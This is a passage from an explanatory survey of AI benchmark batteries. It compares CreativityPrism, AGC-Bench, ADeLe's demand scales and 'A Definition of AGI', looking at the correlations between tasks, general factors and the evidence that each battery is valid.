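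The five tasks also rank models differently from the full benchmark. Across 80 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.56. Ministral 8B, a small model, ranked 69th on the full benchmark but third on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. An experiment on the five tasks is therefore weak evidence about what the 67 datasets measure.

The smaller set does allow a comparison with people, because 201 people did the same tasks. Performance was more consistent across tasks in models than in people. The reliability of the combined score was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, which corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. Models differ enormously in size and training, which could make their scores on different tasks correlate more strongly than people's do. The top person scored 0.65 and the top model 0.53, but there were more than twice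 as many people as models, so the people had more chances to produce an exceptional score.

### CreativityPrism

An average correlation of 0.26 between tasks is far below the 0.78 between AGC-Bench's domains. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, also found weak links between tasks, but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion to Beaty and colleagues. They gave 17 models eight tasks. Three tested divergent thinking (the Alternate Uses Task, the DAT and Torrance questions), three tested creative writing, and two (NeoCoder and CreativeMath) tested reasoning. Five of the eight also appear in AGC-Bench, one in a modified form.

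The tasks produce 17 measures, which Hou and colleagues sort into quality, novelty and diversity. Quality is how well an answer does what the task requires, novelty is how far it departs from known answers, and diversity is how much a model's output varies. Most definitions of creativity merge the last two into originality, but a model can rank much higher on one than on the other. OLMo 2 7B ranked seventh of the 17 models for diversity and sixteenth for novelty, so its answers varied a good deal but stayed close to familiar material.

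Five of the tasks need a model judge. Hou and colleagues checked the judges against human annotators and dropped any measure on which the annotators agreed too little with each other. They dropped the originality score for the Torrance creativity questions because it could not be marked reliably enough, which is also why MMLU left out free writing.

The large commercial and DeepSeek models did much better than smaller open ones at reasoning (0.65 against 0.41) and writing (0.50 against 0.32), but only slightly better at divergent thinking (0.73 against 0.66). Hou and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models for mathematics, code and writing but not for divergent thinking. This fits the "contingent" explanation for why benchmark scores rise together. All 17 models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may have changed.

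Correlations averaged 0.49 between measures from the same domain and 0.34 between measures from different domains. Hou and colleagues conclude that strength in one domain or dimension rarely carries over to another. Correlations were weakest among novelty measures, and some were negative. The researchers see this as a reason to test many kinds of novelty, but faulty measures would also produce weak correlations. For example, NeoCoder's novelty measure counts techniques that human programmers didn't use, whether or not the model's program works, so a nonsensical program would get a perfect score.

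The difference between 0.49 and 0.34 may also have less to do with domains than it seems. According to the paper's list of measures, 16 of the 44 pairs within domains pair two measures of the same task, such as two marks for the same story. If those 16 pairs correlated at 0.8 on average, the other 28 would average 0.32, no higher than the average for pairs from different domains.

### How both results can be true

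Hou and colleagues correlate individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues first average about eleven datasets in each domain and then correlate the averages. A pupil's mark in one history quiz is a poor guide to their mark in the next biology quiz, because each mark depends on a few questions and some luck. The pupil's average marks over a whole year in each subject would agree much better.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each domain has k tests, tests from the same domain correlate at w, and tests from different domains correlate at b. The averages of two domains then correlate at

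kb / (1 + (k − 1)w)

With k = 11 and CreativityPrism's figures, b = 0.34 and w = 0.49, the result is 0.63. The first factor across six such domains would capture 69% of the variance. If w is 0.32, as it could be without the repeated marks, the result rises to 0.89. AGC-Bench's 0.78 lies between the two. CreativityPrism's weak correlations are therefore about what one would expect if there were a strong general factor.

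Someone who wants one model for many kinds of creative work could reasonably choose by AGC-Bench's composite score. For a single job, such as writing advertising slogans, a test of that job would be a better guide, because a model's results on individual tasks vary a lot around its average.

### Scales of demand

AGC-Bench and CreativityPrism both start with scores and look for what those scores have in common. Zhou and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in April 2026, first rate how much each question demands of a solver, then find the level of demand at which a model begins to fail.

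The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it). A separate figure gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

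GPT-4o rates the questions, using a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and called the result ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. On a sample that five people also rated, the average correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's agreed ratings was 0.86.

Two of their examples show how a profile works. In the first, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. In the second, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, and the task is to work out what follows about A and E. That question might be level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

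A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided that no other demand is higher. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.8 in logical reasoning and 2.9 in understanding other minds. If its chance of success follows the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with demand as the difficulty and a discrimination of 1, it has a 69% chance on the logic question and a 25% chance on the question about Sally. A tester can predict that the model will probably fail the second question because its ability to understand other minds is too low. An average accuracy of 70%, for example, would give the same prediction for both questions.

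An ability estimated this way also depends less on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, which gave it an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but the estimate would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison would not change the estimate either, though it would change a composite of z-scores.

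The scales' results for existing tests agree with what a direct reading of the questions suggests. AGIEval's civil service questions, which are meant to measure logical reasoning, also require considerable use of most of the other abilities. MMLU-Pro's questions require a mix of abilities too. Across the 20 benchmarks, questions generally scored low on verbal expression, the scale that covers generating ideas and stories.

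### How well the scales predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used only a question's demand levels to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. The usual measure of such a predictor is the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question.

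The predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to make predictions from the question text. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks too, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. This is strong evidence of predictive validity at the level of single questions, which few benchmarks try to establish.

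This is weaker evidence that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. A predictor using only six of the scales did about as well as one using all 18. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions also correlated above 0.8 with two others, so the questions rarely test it separately from them.

OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the battery already had too few hard questions for it. The scales have no upper limit, so testers could add harder questions for current models without changing the old estimates. Other researchers have begun to reuse the scales, for example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which measures models' tendencies as well as their abilities.

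ADeLe has no scale for originality and marks every answer as right or wrong, so it cannot measure creativity. It is more promising for problem-solving, because a model is less likely to already know the method for a question rated high on both atypicality and reasoning. But the atypicality rating is only GPT-4o's estimate, which outsiders can't check against a model's training data.

### A battery built on human intelligence

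*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MMLU, wrote it with 32 co-authors. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The abilities include fluid intelligence (the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge).

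The battery adapts tests that psychologists use on people and adds up the results to give a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, the sum of ten component scores, of which the highest was 8% and four were zero. The component scores are more informative than the total, because strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another in a sum. With a harmonic mean like the one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, any zero would reduce the whole score to zero.

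Krakauer observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the literature on human tests. This proposal is an exception, but evidence that a test is valid for people doesn't necessarily apply to models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists three open questions: whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines, whether a score means the same thing for differently built systems, and whether conditions such as memory, tools and prompting are comparable.

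Human ability categories may not all carry over to language models. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four human abilities to models' scores but did not get an interpretable result. Zhou and colleagues left out some human abilities because they think measures such as working memory and processing speed reveal little about AI systems.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted. This matters for creativity because models that repeat themselves by default can often produce something different when asked, but users who never ask won't benefit.

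The table compares the six batteries. Each figure for ADeLe is the probability that ADeLe's predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong.

| Battery | What it covers | Main evidence of validity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Many language tasks, with several measures of quality | A factor analysis of 29 models | Debatable factors, and no measure of originality among the tasks analysed |
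| BIG-bench | 204 contributed tasks | Factor analyses of the BBH subset | One average mixes many abilities |
| AGC-Bench | Six domains of creative work in text | Predicts agreement with human creativity ratings (0.34 after controls) | The general factor has no control for size or knowledge |
| CreativityPrism | Quality, novelty and diversity in eight tasks | Checks of its model judges against people | 17 older models, and novelty measures that disagree |
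| ADeLe | 11 abilities, five areas of knowledge, atypicality and volume | Predicts success on single questions (0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.75 on new benchmarks) | No scale for originality |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Abilities from a theory of human intelligence | Decades of research on people | Unclear whether the tests measure the same abilities in models |
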